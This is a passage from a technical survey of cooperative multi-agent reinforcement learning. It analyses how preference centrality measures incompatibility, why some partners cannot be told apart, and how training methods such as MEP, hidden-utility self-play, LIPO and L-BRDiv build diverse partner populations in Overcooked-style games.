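A rising mean can occur alongside a preference for older partners for two very different reasons. The newcomers may be improving only with copies of themselves, as in the four-policy example, or they may be improving with nearly every policy without becoming the best partner for most of them. Suppose that policies 1 and 2 score 90 together, and policy 3 scores only 20 with each of them. Policy 4 is then added and scores 80 with policy 1, 79 with policy 2 and 70 with policy 3. The newcomer's average with the others has risen from 20 to 76.3. Policies 1 and 2 still do best with each other, so policy 4 has only one incoming edge, from policy 3, and $\eta = 0.67$. By Li and colleagues' test, this is cooperative incompatibility,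 yet policy 4 is clearly the best choice for someone who does not know which of the other policies they will be paired with.

The published diagnosis does not show whether MEP's new policies were bad partners or merely not the best ones; only the scores themselves would show that. Li and colleagues also do not specify whether the mean includes self-play, which kitchen they used, or how many games each cell is based on.

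### Small differences and large failures

The problems below follow from the definitions, and the examples are invented. Little or nothing seems to have been published about these problems. In the journal version, Li and colleagues list limitations of their training method, mainly the amount of computing it needs and a ranking threshold that is hard to set, but they do not criticise the measure.

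Suppose three policies have $w(1,2) = 97$, $w(1,3) = 95$ and $w(2,3) = 96$. Policies 1 and 2 do best with each other, so policy 3 joins with $\eta = 1$, the worst possible value. Yet switching to policy 3 as a partner lowers policy 1's score by only 2 points and policy 2's by only 1. Someone who read only the centrality matrix could not tell this case from one where policy 3 scored 0 with both.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Let policies 1 and 2 score 50 together, and let policy 3 score 0 with both. A newcomer scores 60 with policy 1, 59 with policy 2 and 1 with policy 3. All three older policies point to the newcomer because each scores higher with it than with either of the others. The newcomer therefore has a perfect $\eta$ of 0, although it barely cooperates with policy 3.

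Whether the newcomer causes this depends on policy 3. If policy 3 also scores 0 with its own copy, it may play badly with any partner. If it scores 100 with its own copy, a much better partner for it is possible, and the newcomer has a regret of at least 99 points. The preference graph is the same in both cases because it leaves out self-play. Leaving out self-play makes the graph useful, but it also removes the easiest way to check whether a partner plays well.

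If there are no ties and the best score found so far with partner $j$ is taken over the other policies in the population, excluding a copy of $j$, then a policy has zero regret with $j$ when it has an edge from $j$, and some regret otherwise. Preference centrality $\eta$ is therefore the share of partners with whom a policy has any regret. It counts a regret of 1 point the same as a regret of 90 points, and it compares a policy only with alternatives that already exist.

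This also explains why M, the policy from the previous section that cooks tolerably with everyone, fails the learning test. In the matrix with two onion policies and two tomato policies, M has $\eta = 1$ because each specialist scores highest with the other of its kind. Yet M's average of 60 with the other four policies is the highest in the group. The four specialists have lower $\eta$, although each scores only 10 points with two of the three other specialists. A method that selected policies by $\eta$ alone would therefore reject M.

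One possible fix is to add a margin, so that a policy points to every partner with whom it scores within, say, 5 points of its best. All three policies in the first example would then have $\eta = 0$, which fairly describes a group that scores 95 or more in every pairing. But a margin would not reveal the newcomer that scores 1 point with policy 3, because all of policy 3's scores with others are within 5 points of its best. That failure is visible only in the score itself, or in policy 3's score with its own copy.

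### A fixed number of edges

If there are no ties, every policy has exactly one outgoing edge, so the $n$ policies have $n$ incoming edges in total. This limits the possible centrality values, regardless of how well the policies cooperate.

For a start, only one policy can have $\eta = 0$ once there are three or more. Two such policies would need $n-1$ incoming edges each, or $2(n-1)$ in total, and this exceeds $n$ whenever $n$ is greater than 2. The average value is fixed as well:

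$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \eta(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1} = \frac{n-2}{n-1}.$$

The average preference centrality is always 0.67 with four policies, as in the last row of both four-policy processes above, and always about 0.98 with fifty. Comparing two training methods by this average would therefore be pointless. Only which policies have low values is informative, particularly whether they are the newest ones.

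With three policies, the centrality values can vary even less. If $w(i,j) = w(j,i)$, the two policies with the highest joint score must point to each other, and the third must point to one of them. The three values are therefore always 0, 0.5 and 1, whether the policies cooperate perfectly or barely cooperate. Li and colleagues' illustration shows this effect, since the matrices for the failing and ideal processes both contain a 0.50 and a 0.67, but in different places.

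Similar policies can split the count, just as similar candidates split the vote in an election where each voter can name only one. In the ideal process above, policy 4 has $\eta = 0$. We can add a policy 5 that plays almost exactly like policy 4 and scores 13.1 with policy 1, 13.9 with policy 2, 15.1 with policy 3 and 16 with policy 4. Policies 1, 3 and 4 then point to policy 5, while policies 2 and 5 point to policy 4.

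This gives $\eta(4) = 0.5$ and $\eta(5) = 0.25$. Policy 4 is as good a partner as before, but its value has risen from 0 to 0.5. Policy 5 fails the test because policy 2 scores 0.1 points less with policy 5 than with policy 4. Neighbouring policies in training are often near-copies, so vote-splitting is likely in practice.

Removing a policy can change the values just as much. In the first four-policy process, policy 4 joined with $\eta = 1$. Without policy 2, policy 3 would do best with policy 4, whose $\eta$ would fall to 0.5. Policy 3's own $\eta$ would fall from 0.67 to 0, because both remaining policies would point to it. These values would change even though the scores between policies 1, 3 and 4 would not. An $\eta$ value therefore describes a policy's place in one population, and values from experiments that used different partners cannot be compared.

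A perfect newcomer is impossible in some populations. If the population already contains a best response to policy $j$ other than $j$ itself, such as a perfectly matched training partner, a newcomer can at most tie that policy's score with $j$. Li and colleagues call $\eta = 0$ "hard or even impossible" to reach. Their training framework, COLE, therefore accepts a new policy whose $\eta$ ranks among the best few in the population.

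### Ties and noise

The definition tells each policy to keep the edge with the highest weight, but it contains no rule for ties. Suppose that four policies score 100 in every pairing, so that there is no incompatibility of any kind. The newest policy's $\eta$ then depends on how the program handles equal scores:

| Rule for ties | $\eta$ of policy 4 |
|---|---|
| Point to the oldest of the best partners | 1 |
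| Point to the newest of the best partners | 0 |
| Point to all of the best partners | 0 |
| Divide the edge equally among them | 0.67 |

When several policies tie for the maximum, the Python library NumPy returns the first one. If the policies are listed in order of training, this is the oldest of those tied. A researcher who does not notice this would find a preference for older partners even where none exists.

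Exact ties are not rare in Overcooked, because every soup is worth 20 points and each pair's average over ten games is therefore a multiple of 2. Many policies from the start of training score 0 with everyone, so they have only ties. M from the previous section also scores exactly 60 with each of the four specialists, although its own edge does not affect its $\eta$.

If scores differ slightly by chance, there will be fewer exact ties, but the edges will depend on luck. In the first four-policy process, policies 1 and 2 scored 10 together. Suppose their true average is 8.5 and they had a few unusually good games. With the correct score, policy 2 would do best with policy 3, at 9 points, and policy 3 would join with $\eta = 0.5$ instead of 1. The error would carry over into every later generation, since each new sub-preference graph reuses the old scores. Having the highest-scoring pairs play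 again would catch many such errors.

The problem is worse in large populations, because a newcomer has to beat the highest of many noisy scores to receive an edge. If fifty policies all cooperate equally well and their measured scores have small random errors, each of the 49 older policies is equally likely to point to any of its 49 possible partners. The newcomer then receives one incoming edge on average, which gives $\eta \approx 0.98$. A training method that had reached and maintained the best possible level of cooperation would therefore look almost as bad as one whose new policies could not cooperate with any others.

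A newcomer that really is better can also do badly. Suppose that, with every older policy, it is better than all its rivals by one standard error, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. It would get an edge from only about 13 per cent of the older policies, so its $\eta$ would be about 0.87. Even with a lead of three standard errors, its expected $\eta$ is about 0.24, well above the 0 needed to pass the test. More games per pair would shrink the standard error and make a given lead easier to detect.

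They would not remove the differences between training runs. In tests of two versions of their own method with the human proxy, Li and colleagues report standard errors over five random seeds that range from about 5 to 35 points, depending on the kitchen and starting position. These figures measure variation across training runs, not the error in a single cell of a payoff matrix. But they suggest that preference graphs could differ considerably from one training process to the next, and the MEP diagnosis shows a graph from only one process.

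Still, chance probably does not explain the whole MEP result. If the policies were equally good, random errors would give each about one incoming edge, and no policy would stand out much. Li and colleagues describe certain older policies that many others did best with. This suggests that each of those policies had many incoming edges, in which case they were probably better partners than the newer policies, though perhaps only slightly.

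## When one policy can suit several partner populations

A low entry in a payoff matrix can mean that training failed to find a good policy, or that no policy could have done well with all the partners in the test. Better training can fix the incompatibility only in the first case. The matrix is not enough to tell the two cases apart, because it contains only policies that have already been trained.

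### When every policy must lose with someone

Suppose an agent may be playing with partner A or partner B, and it reaches a point where it has to act. Two premises are enough to show that it will do worse than it could with at least one of them:

1. No action at that point is best with both A and B.
2. Nothing the agent has observed so far differs between A and B.

A policy picks actions based on observations, so if the observations are the same with both partners, it picks the same action with both, or uses the same probabilities if it picks at random. Since no action is best with both, it must lose points with A or with B. More memory would not help, because past observations would not distinguish the partners either.

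When there are only two actions, the unavoidable loss is easy to calculate. Let the wrong action cost $d_A$ points with A and $d_B$ with B. A policy that takes A's preferred action with probability $x$ loses $(1-x)d_A$ on average with A and $x\,d_B$ with B. The best guarantee comes from making these losses equal, which leaves

$$\frac{d_A d_B}{d_A + d_B}$$

with each partner. Two strangers who step aside at the same moment in the corridor are in this position. The wrong side costs 1 point, so every policy loses at least half a point on average with people who keep right or with people who keep left.

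In many of the failures described so far, one of the premises does not hold. In Gessler and colleagues' Button Game, a single way of guessing was correct with every partner, and practice with random button presses was enough for an agent to learn it. In Distant Tomato, the agent does need to act differently with onion cooks and tomato cooks, but it can see a tomato in its partner's hands before it adds anything to the pot. The onion agent failed because it had never played with a partner for whom looking was useful.

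Expected scores are averages, so a policy that is a best response to each of two populations is also a best response to any mixture of them. In the onion and tomato example, O does better than T or M in a population with 60 per cent onion cooks and in one with 90 per cent. O therefore suits both populations by the usual standard, even though it fails with the tomato cooks in each.

If one population has 90 per cent onion cooks and another has 90 per cent tomato cooks, none of the three policies is best for both. M would average 60 points in each, compared with 91 for the specialist suited to that population's majority.

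### The price of identifying a partner

A policy that can tell its partners apart escapes this dilemma, but usually at a price. Suppose it spends a share $\tau$ of the episode identifying its partner, scores nothing during that time, and then cooks whatever the partner cooks. It earns $100(1-\tau)$ points with both kinds of cook. O averages $10 + 90p$, where $p$ is the share of onion cooks, so identification is better than O if

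$$100(1-\tau) > 10 + 90p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \tau < 0.9(1-p).$$

The policy must also beat M's 60 points, which requires $\tau < 0.4$. When half the partners cook onions, M is the stronger alternative, and the policy can use up to 160 steps of a 400-step episode to identify its partner. This limit falls to 36 steps at $p = 0.9$ and to fewer than four at $p = 0.99$. If only the average score counts, there is less reason to check for tomato cooks when they are rarer.

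*ReCollab* (2025), which uses a large language model to classify teammates, gives a realistic value for $\tau$. The agent observes its teammate for 20 steps of a 400-step episode, then switches to the best response for the type it identifies. With $\tau = 0.05$ and perfect classification, identification would beat O whenever more than about 5.6 per cent of the partners cook tomatoes. If the agent misjudged one partner in ten, its average would fall from 95 points to about 86, and O would be better once 85 per cent of the partners cooked onions.

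During those 20 steps, however, the *ReCollab* agent plays the best response to a default teammate. In the kitchen, this would mean cooking onions until the partner turns out to prefer tomatoes. Such a policy still scores 100 with onion cooks, because the agent cooks onions while it identifies its partner. With tomato cooks it scores $10\tau + 100(1-\tau) = 100 - 90\tau$, which is better than O for any $\tau$ below 1.

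However, starting with a guess can do lasting damage. Suppose identification takes a fifth of the episode, $p = 0.9$, and a tomato cook who sees onions go into the pot refuses to share the work from then on, so that the pair earns points at a rate of only 30 per full episode. The agent that opens with onions now scores 26 with tomato cooks and 92.6 on average. An agent that waits before touching the pot scores 80 with everybody. Guessing still gives the higher average, but tomato cooks would be much better off with the agent that waits.

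### Partners who adapt in turn

In the extreme case, a single wrong move ends cooperation for good. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use the following repeated game, in which Alice picks a column and Bob a row:

| | Alice plays $a_1$ | Alice plays $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bob plays $b_1$ | 2 | 0 |
| Bob plays $b_2$ | 0 | 2 |
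| Bob plays $b_3$ | 1 | 1 |

One possible Bob plays $b_1$ as long as Alice plays $a_1$, but switches to $b_3$ forever if she ever plays $a_2$. Another plays $b_2$ as long as she plays $a_2$, but switches to $b_3$ forever if she ever plays $a_1$. Alice could earn 2 points per round with either if she knew which Bob she had. His first move tells her, but by then her own first move may have made him switch to $b_3$. She can guarantee at most 1.5 points on average, by choosing at random between the two actions and staying with her choice.

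It is pessimistic to assume that partners in a cooperative game never forgive, although Loftin and Oliehoek point out that a partner might well retreat to a safe strategy after an unexpected move. Their main result concerns partners who always forgive. They call Bob's strategy open-ended if the long-run average payoff Alice gets from committing to a fixed action doesn't depend on what happened before. They define Alice's regret as the difference between the best such average and what she actually earns.

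Now let the two players choose among $N$ actions, and pay them 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For $N \geq 3$, Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for every learning algorithm Alice might use, there is an open-ended Bob with whom her regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. With three actions the bound is about 0.06, with ten it is 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as $N$ grows.

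The proof constructs a different Bob to defeat each kind of learner. If Alice eventually settles on one action, Bob plays at random until she has probably settled, then matches only the action she was least likely to choose. If Alice never stops experimenting, Bob works out how long she will probably stay with each action, plays at random for that long, and would match her only if she stayed longer. She keeps switching too early and earns about $1/N$ per round, although any action would have earned her 1 in the long run if she had stuck to it. If Alice might do either, the proof uses whichever Bob reduces her earnings more.

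These Bobs are contrived, but a milder version of the problem arises with fictitious play, a standard learning rule that responds to the frequencies of the partner's past actions. In the game in the table, if Alice has played $a_1$ for 1,000 rounds, a Bob who uses this rule will switch only after more than 1,000 rounds of $a_2$. The time Alice needs to test an action therefore grows with the length of their history. Earlier algorithms that guarantee zero regret assume that this time is bounded or grows slowly.

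The theorem rules out a policy that learns to cooperate with every forgiving partner. It does not show that such failures are common, since it assumes that Bob knows Alice's algorithm in advance and that the players have infinitely many rounds. For learners that might either settle or keep experimenting, Bob's strategy may not be computable, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some algorithm could succeed with all computable partners. They propose assuming instead that Bob adapts only in ways that make sense given his beliefs about Alice. For example, if Bob is sure that Alice will play $a_1$, he has no reason to prepare a punishment, because always playing $b_1$ is simpler and earns just as much.

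An outsider may fail to cooperate even with partners who learn rationally and cooperate well with each other. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) considers such partners in games where players have private payoffs that may differ, so these are not common-payoff games. Members of the population can open each game with an agreed sequence of moves to signal what they want. An outsider who has never seen the right sequence must guess it. With three actions and four opening moves, the chance of guessing right is 1 in 81.

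An agent can solve this problem by watching members of the population play with each other, but copying their behaviour for a whole game would require a number of recorded games that grows exponentially with the game's length. Loftin and colleagues show that the agent only needs to imitate a member during the opening phase and then commit to a strategy that makes cooperation a rational partner's best reply. The data requirement still grows exponentially, but only with the length of the opening.

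### The minimum coverage set

Rahman, Cui and Stone introduce the minimum coverage set in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. It is the smallest set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible partner policy, so its size is the number of different responses a game requires.

Their formal definition is slightly weaker and requires only that no member can be removed. Suppose that policy X is best with partner A, policy Y is best with partner B, and policy Z is best with both. The set {X, Y} meets the formal definition because neither policy can be removed, even though {Z} is smaller.

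If the smallest set has one member, that policy is a best response to everyone. Every incompatibility in the game is then avoidable, and the agent doesn't need to know who its partner is. If the set has two or more members, no policy is best with all partners. With only onion cooks and tomato cooks as partners, the set is {O, T}. A policy that identifies its partner first is not a best response to either, because it loses $100\tau$ points with both. If identifying the partner lost no points, this policy would be best with both, and the set would have one member.

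The size of the set does not show how much the score must drop if we use only one policy. If O scored 99 with tomato cooks instead of 10, the set would still have two members, but hardly anyone would need the second.

Rahman and colleagues give the size for several small games. It is three in a game where the players repeatedly choose among three actions, and four in a game where teammates head for the corners of a grid. In a foraging game with three objects, it is six, one for each order of collecting them, but their search algorithm found only four or five of the six. For larger games, listing a best response to each of infinitely many partners is infeasible.

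The size of the set also depends on which partners count as possible. In these experiments, agents received no information about their teammates' actions, which ruled out partners who sabotage the game unless they see a secret handshake. If such partners were allowed, each handshake could require its own response, and the set could become enormous even in a simple game.

### One policy with memory, or a library

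When the coverage set has several members, an agent has to behave like different members with different partners. One way is to train a single policy that has memory, usually a recurrent network, alongside many partners. Rahman and colleagues did this with a network that kept its memory from one episode to the next. The agent's only information about its teammate was the reward at the end of each episode, so it had to use its first episodes to identify the teammate.

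The other way is to store a library of best responses and add a selector that decides which to use. *RecBayes* (2025) describes a version in which the selector starts with a probability for each known team and task and updates it after every observation. If $p_t(k)$ is the probability of case $k$ at time $t$ and $\pi^k$ is the stored response, the agent chooses action $a$ after history $h_t$ with probability

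$$\pi_t(a \mid h_t) = \sum_k p_t(k)\,\pi^k(a \mid h_t).$$

Averaging policies in this way can be worse than following any one of them. An agent that assigns equal probability to onions and tomatoes might put one of each into the same pot, which makes a worthless soup. Committing to one policy for a while avoids this, but a wrong choice then takes longer to correct.

In principle, a policy with memory can do anything that a library with a selector can do, and it can also learn when a test is worthwhile, but training may not find such a policy. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested two kinds of transformer meant to adapt using the history in their input. Their scores with four families of scripted teammates in six layouts did not rise over successive episodes, even when their input included the teammates' actions. Both were trained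 to predict actions, so the result may not apply to policies that learn directly from reward.

### Selecting a best response by inferred intent

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, by Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, compares the two designs more clearly. It uses a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and picks one of four letters. Bob sees the letter and either guesses the number, for 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or passes for 0. He then learns the true number. Different Alices use different codes to match letters to numbers.

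A Bob with memory can do well here without knowing the code in advance. If the numbers are equally likely and he passes whenever he sees a letter for the first time, he scores about 12 of the 16 points with any consistent one-to-one code. Yet when Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with a growing pool of Alices, he learned a fixed way of playing instead of adapting. A selector that chose among several specialised Bobs did about as well as the single Bob when the pool was small and clearly better when it was large.

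Their system for Overcooked, TBS, begins with ten pairs of agents trained with different random bonuses for actions such as picking up plates. It measures how similar two pairs are by dividing their cross-play scores by their self-play scores, then clusters the pairs by similarity. This produced three clusters in the Large Room layout. TBS then trains one best response per cluster.

To choose among them during a game, TBS predicts what the partner will do next, such as putting an onion into a particular pot. It has one prediction network for each cluster and another trained on all the clusters. At every step, it selects the cluster whose predictions so far have been closest to those of the general network. The first choice is random because there are no predictions to compare yet.

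Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven Overcooked kitchens with ten agents it had not trained with. TBS matched or beat a single best response in six kitchens when the players could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. When the researchers increased the training pool from 5 to 75 agents in Counter Circuit, both methods improved, but TBS improved more. The single best response therefore kept improving with additional partners in Overcooked, whereas it had stopped improving in the signalling game.

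In two further tests, TBS did better when it identified the partner from a longer stretch of behaviour, and worse when it reconsidered its choice less often. The partners in these tests had fixed policies, which favours a long memory. If a partner changed plans, old observations could be misleading.

The gain may not come entirely from recognising partners. The published settings list 40 million training steps for a best response, so three specialists together probably had three times as much training as the single policy. But removing either the clustering or the selection lowered the score, so both seem to contribute. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that TBS depends on a hand-made list of intentions, and that too coarse a list can merge different strategies. The test partners were also trained with the same method as the pool, and no people took part.

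### When the partner is out of sight

A restricted view makes it harder to tell partners apart. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use Burrito-PO, a cooking game in which each player sees only a small square around itself. When they tried a three-by-three-cell view, players never saw their partner in the layout that separates the cooks. They settled on seven by seven, which shows the partner some of the time.

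PIP trains one policy with memory and adds a second recurrent network to predict where the partner is now, where it will be up to 20 steps later, what it will do in the next few steps, and what it tends to do in the longer run. The policy uses these predictions when choosing actions. PIP also changes the training partners, which come from a generative model. That model learns from a version that had access to both players' views, to help it distinguish behaviours that look alike from one player's view.

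Yang and colleagues tested PIP with 12 unfamiliar partners per layout, each with its own preferences. The table shows mean scores with standard errors:

| Layout | PIP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 ± 12.2 | 165.5 ± 10.6 |
| Hallway | 78.1 ± 5.3 | 61.5 ± 5.1 |
| Forced Coordination | 25.4 ± 8.9 | 24.0 ± 4.3 |
| Ring | 125.8 ± 5.6 | 77.3 ± 5.9 |

The difference in Forced Coordination is well within the margin of error. In a version of Overcooked's Counter Circuit with a five-by-five view, PIP scored 402 and the better of two rivals scored 350. In Burrito-PO, 66 people each played with PIP and both rivals. They scored highest with PIP and ranked it first most often.

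In the Open layout, the new training partners alone raised the score from 163.3 to 181.6, and the predictions alone raised it to 183.1. Together they raised it to 249.0. The predictions seem to help mainly when training has included enough different partners, though this comparison covers only one layout. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from recognising a partner's preferences, because knowing where a hidden partner is would help even if all partners behaved alike.

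Yang and colleagues say the main limitation is that the prediction network needs the partner's true positions and later actions as training data. A simulator supplies these automatically, but they may be expensive or impossible to collect elsewhere. PIP also takes 1.8 times as long as competing methods to choose an action. The 12 software partners in each layout followed fixed policies, so only the games with people tested PIP with partners who could adapt to it.

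## Best responses to a partner population prepared in advance

An agent is unlikely to learn to work with kinds of partner it never meets in training. Most methods for reducing cooperative incompatibility therefore have two stages. The developer first builds a population of $K$ partners and freezes their policies, then trains a new policy as an approximate best response to that population. In the basic version, the new policy is equally likely to be paired with each partner.

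If the population has no tomato cook, training doesn't reward the new policy for learning what to do with tomatoes. But adding one may not be enough. With seven onion cooks and one tomato cook, policy O from the earlier example fails with the tomato cook but still has a higher average score than M, the policy that works passably with everyone.

Most of the research has gone into building the population.

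### Saved versions of self-play policies

Strouse, McKee and colleagues proposed fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). The method runs self-play with $R$ different random seeds and saves each policy at $C$ points in training, which gives a population of $RC$ partners. A new policy then trains with this population. The early versions play badly, so the new policy also gets practice with unskilled partners.

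Nothing in this method makes the runs settle on different conventions. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where two players must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. Across five experiments with four self-play policies each, the policies covered an average of only 2.8 landmarks, and in one experiment all four went to the western one. Saving earlier versions of a policy adds partners that are worse at reaching the same landmark.

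Fictitious co-play can still do well with new partners from the same source as its training partners. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani tested it in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* with self-play policies it had not trained with. The pairs served an average of 5.97 dishes per game across the five standard Overcooked kitchens, from 3.77 in Counter Circuit to 8.00 in Forced Coordination. Fictitious co-play failed with the scripted tomato cook in Distant Tomato because of a habit that all its training partners shared.

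### A bonus for acting differently

Zhao, Song and colleagues introduced maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) in 2021 to make the partners differ on purpose. (This is the method that failed Li and colleagues' preference-centrality test.) MEP trains all the partners at the same time. Let $\bar\pi(a \mid o)$ be the probability of action $a$ after observation $o$, averaged over the population. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, each partner plays with its own copy and maximises

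$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(r_t + \eta\,\mathcal{H}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\Big)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the shared reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how evenly the average policy spreads its probability over the actions.

The entropy rises when the partners disagree, but also when each acts at random. In the corridor, a policy that always keeps right and another that always keeps left average to an even split, which has the highest possible entropy. Two policies that each choose a side by coin toss produce the same average. They would collide half the time, which lowers their reward from the game. But where the choice of action doesn't affect the score, partners can earn the bonus by acting at random, without differing in any way that matters to a teammate.

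MEP also changes the second stage. It ranks the partners from 1, for the one with whom the new policy scores highest, to $K$, for the one with whom it scores lowest. It then draws each partner with probability proportional to its rank raised to the power $\beta$. With four partners and $\beta = 1$, the partner ranked 4 gets 40 per cent of the games and the partner ranked 1 gets 10 per cent.

Suppose the four partners are three onion cooks and one tomato cook. O would still average 64 points under these probabilities, more than M's 60. With $\beta = 2$, the tomato cook would get 53 per cent of the games and M would become the better response. The sampling can therefore protect a minority, but only if the weighting is strong enough. It also gives many games to any partner who is simply incompetent.

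Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with MEP and with fictitious co-play, then tested them with scripted partners. In the landmark game, where a successful meeting earns 2 points, MEP averaged 1.45 and fictitious co-play 0.93. In Overcooked, MEP averaged 33.8 and fictitious co-play 40.5, but the results varied too much between runs to rank the two methods reliably.

Two teams can act differently and still follow the same convention. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, illustrate this with two pairs of cooks who divide the work the same way but walk different routes. The pairs could swap partners without losing any points.

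Their Blind Bandits game shows how this can cause a training method to fail. Two players each go left or right several times without seeing the other's moves. Many conventions lead to a payoff $S$, and these are all compatible with each other. Only one convention leads to another payoff, $G$, and it is incompatible with the rest. A method called ADAP, which rewards differences in action probabilities, typically produced several conventions that all led to $S$. The population was varied by ADAP's measure, but it contained no suitable partner for a player aiming for $G$.

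### Partners with private rewards

Yu and colleagues' hidden-utility self-play varies the partners' rewards instead. Each partner receives a private reward for certain events, such as picking up a plate or putting a tomato into a pot. If $e_t$ lists the events at step $t$ and $u$ is a randomly drawn list of weights, the partner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(r_t + u \cdot e_t\big)\right].$$

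A second policy trains alongside it as a best response. Repeating this with many values of $u$ gives a pool of partners with different habits. A large weight on tomatoes, for example, would produce a tomato cook. The final agent then trains with this pool. The more broadly trained agent in Distant Tomato, which did far better with the scripted tomato cook, was trained using hidden-utility self-play.

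The private rewards can only encourage habits that the list of events describes. If the list omits walking direction, no choice of weights directly rewards going clockwise round Coordination Ring, and the final agent may still collide with people who walk that way. Sarkar and colleagues object that such methods require a designer to specify the possible rewards, which may be impractical in a complex environment.

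### Partners trained to fail with each other

LIPO, which Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul published in 2023, uses incompatibility itself as the measure of variety. Each policy $i$ in the population maximises

$$w(i,i) - \lambda \max_{j \neq i} w(i,j).$$

Training rewards the policy for doing well with a copy of itself and penalizes it for doing well with the other policy it is most compatible with. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

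Sarkar and colleagues derive a justification for this approach. Suppose that we could always give a partner the best match from the population. If we add policy $n$, the expected score rises by at least

$$q_n\Big[w(n,n) - \max_{j<n} w(n,j)\Big],$$

where $q_n$ is the probability that a real partner plays exactly like $n$. Before the addition, the best match for such a partner scored $\max_j w(n,j)$. Afterwards, a copy of $n$ is available and scores $w(n,n)$. With $\lambda = 1$, LIPO's objective is the expression in brackets, without the factor $q_n$.

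In Blind Bandits this works as intended. Once the first policy has settled on $S$, any other policy that leads to $S$ gains $S$ in self-play and loses $S$ in cross-play, for a total of 0, while the convention that leads to $G$ keeps its full value. The second policy consistently found the $G$ convention in ten independent repetitions.

BRDiv, by Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2023), compares each policy's score with its intended partner against its scores with all the others. If the two seats are interchangeable, the whole population maximises

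$$\sum_i w(i,i) + 2\alpha \sum_{i \neq j} \big[w(i,i) - w(i,j)\big].$$

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* shows how such objectives can prefer the wrong population. Its example is the game from the discussion of payoff matrices in which players head for the corners of a grid, called Weighted Cooperative Reaching. The shared score depends on the pair of corners:

| | A | B | C | D |
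|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A complete population needs a policy for each corner, but two policies for A and two for B look more varied, as the earlier comparison showed. The objectives give these values:

| Objective | One policy for each corner | Two for A and two for B |
|---|---|---|
| BRDiv | $36 + 120\alpha$ | $40 + 160\alpha$ |
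| LIPO, penalty summed over all others | $36 - 48\alpha$ | $40 - 40\alpha$ |
| LIPO, penalty for the closest match only | $36 - 24\lambda$ | $40 - 40\lambda$ |

BRDiv and the summed form of LIPO prefer the population without C and D for every positive weight. The last row follows from the LIPO formula given by Loo and colleagues, under which this failure is avoidable. Each duplicate scores 10 with its twin, so the complete population has the higher value once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/4.

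A very large weight causes a different problem. Above $\lambda = 2/3$, a population with one policy for A, one for B and two that never reach any corner has a higher value than the complete population, because a policy that always scores 0 has no cross-play score to penalise. Rahman and colleagues report that large weights led LIPO to produce incompetent partners.

The harm in this example is modest, because an agent that knows only corners A and B can still score 6 out of a possible 8 with a partner who goes to C. The harm is much greater in the onion and tomato example, where the missing response is worth 90 points.

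### Constraints instead of a fixed penalty

The same paper proposes L-BRDiv, which turns the penalty into a set of constraints. The method trains partners $p_i$ together with a matching response $s_i$ for each, and maximises the sum of the scores $w(s_i,p_i)$ subject to

$$w(s_i,p_i) \geq w(s_j,p_i) + \tau \quad\text{and}\quad w(s_i,p_i) \geq w(s_i,p_j) + \tau$$

for every $j \neq i$. Each partner must do better with its own response than with anyone else's, by at least a small margin $\tau$. Beyond this margin, a lower cross-play score brings no further benefit.

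In Weighted Cooperative Reaching, the margin was 0.5. Two policies for corner A violate the constraints because both score 10 with either partner. A policy for corner C satisfies them because it scores 8 with its intended partner and at most 6 with the others. During training, each constraint has its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which grows while the policies violate the constraint and falls towards zero once they satisfy it. Nobody therefore has to choose a single penalty for the whole population.

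L-BRDiv was the only one of the three methods to find all four corners. Rahman and colleagues then trained an agent with each population and tested it with scripted partners, repeating the whole process four times. L-BRDiv's agents scored significantly higher than the others in three of four games. The exception was an unweighted version of the reaching game, in which players at different corners always score 0. In that version, all three methods found all four corners.

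The developer still has to choose the number of policies in advance, and a population smaller than the minimum coverage set leaves some partners without their best response. The constraints also do not account for why two policies fail together, so a partner that sabotages every stranger easily satisfies them.

### Handshakes

LIPO and BRDiv reward a policy for scoring in self-play and penalise it for scoring in cross-play, where it is paired with other policies. A policy therefore does best under these objectives if it can distinguish the two situations and play badly in cross-play.

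This is why the handshakes described earlier arise. In an example from Sarkar and colleagues, one cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. A copy of the same policy will pick it up. If the plate stays where it is, the cook treats the partner as a stranger and ruins the game, perhaps by doing nothing for the rest of the episode.

A few invented numbers show how attractive this is. Let $\lambda = 0.5$, and let the population already contain an onion cook who scores 100 with its own copy. These are three candidates for the next place:

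| New policy | With its own copy | With the onion cook | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary onion cook | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Tomato cook | 100 | 10 | 95 |
| Onion cook with a handshake | 98 | 0 | 98 |

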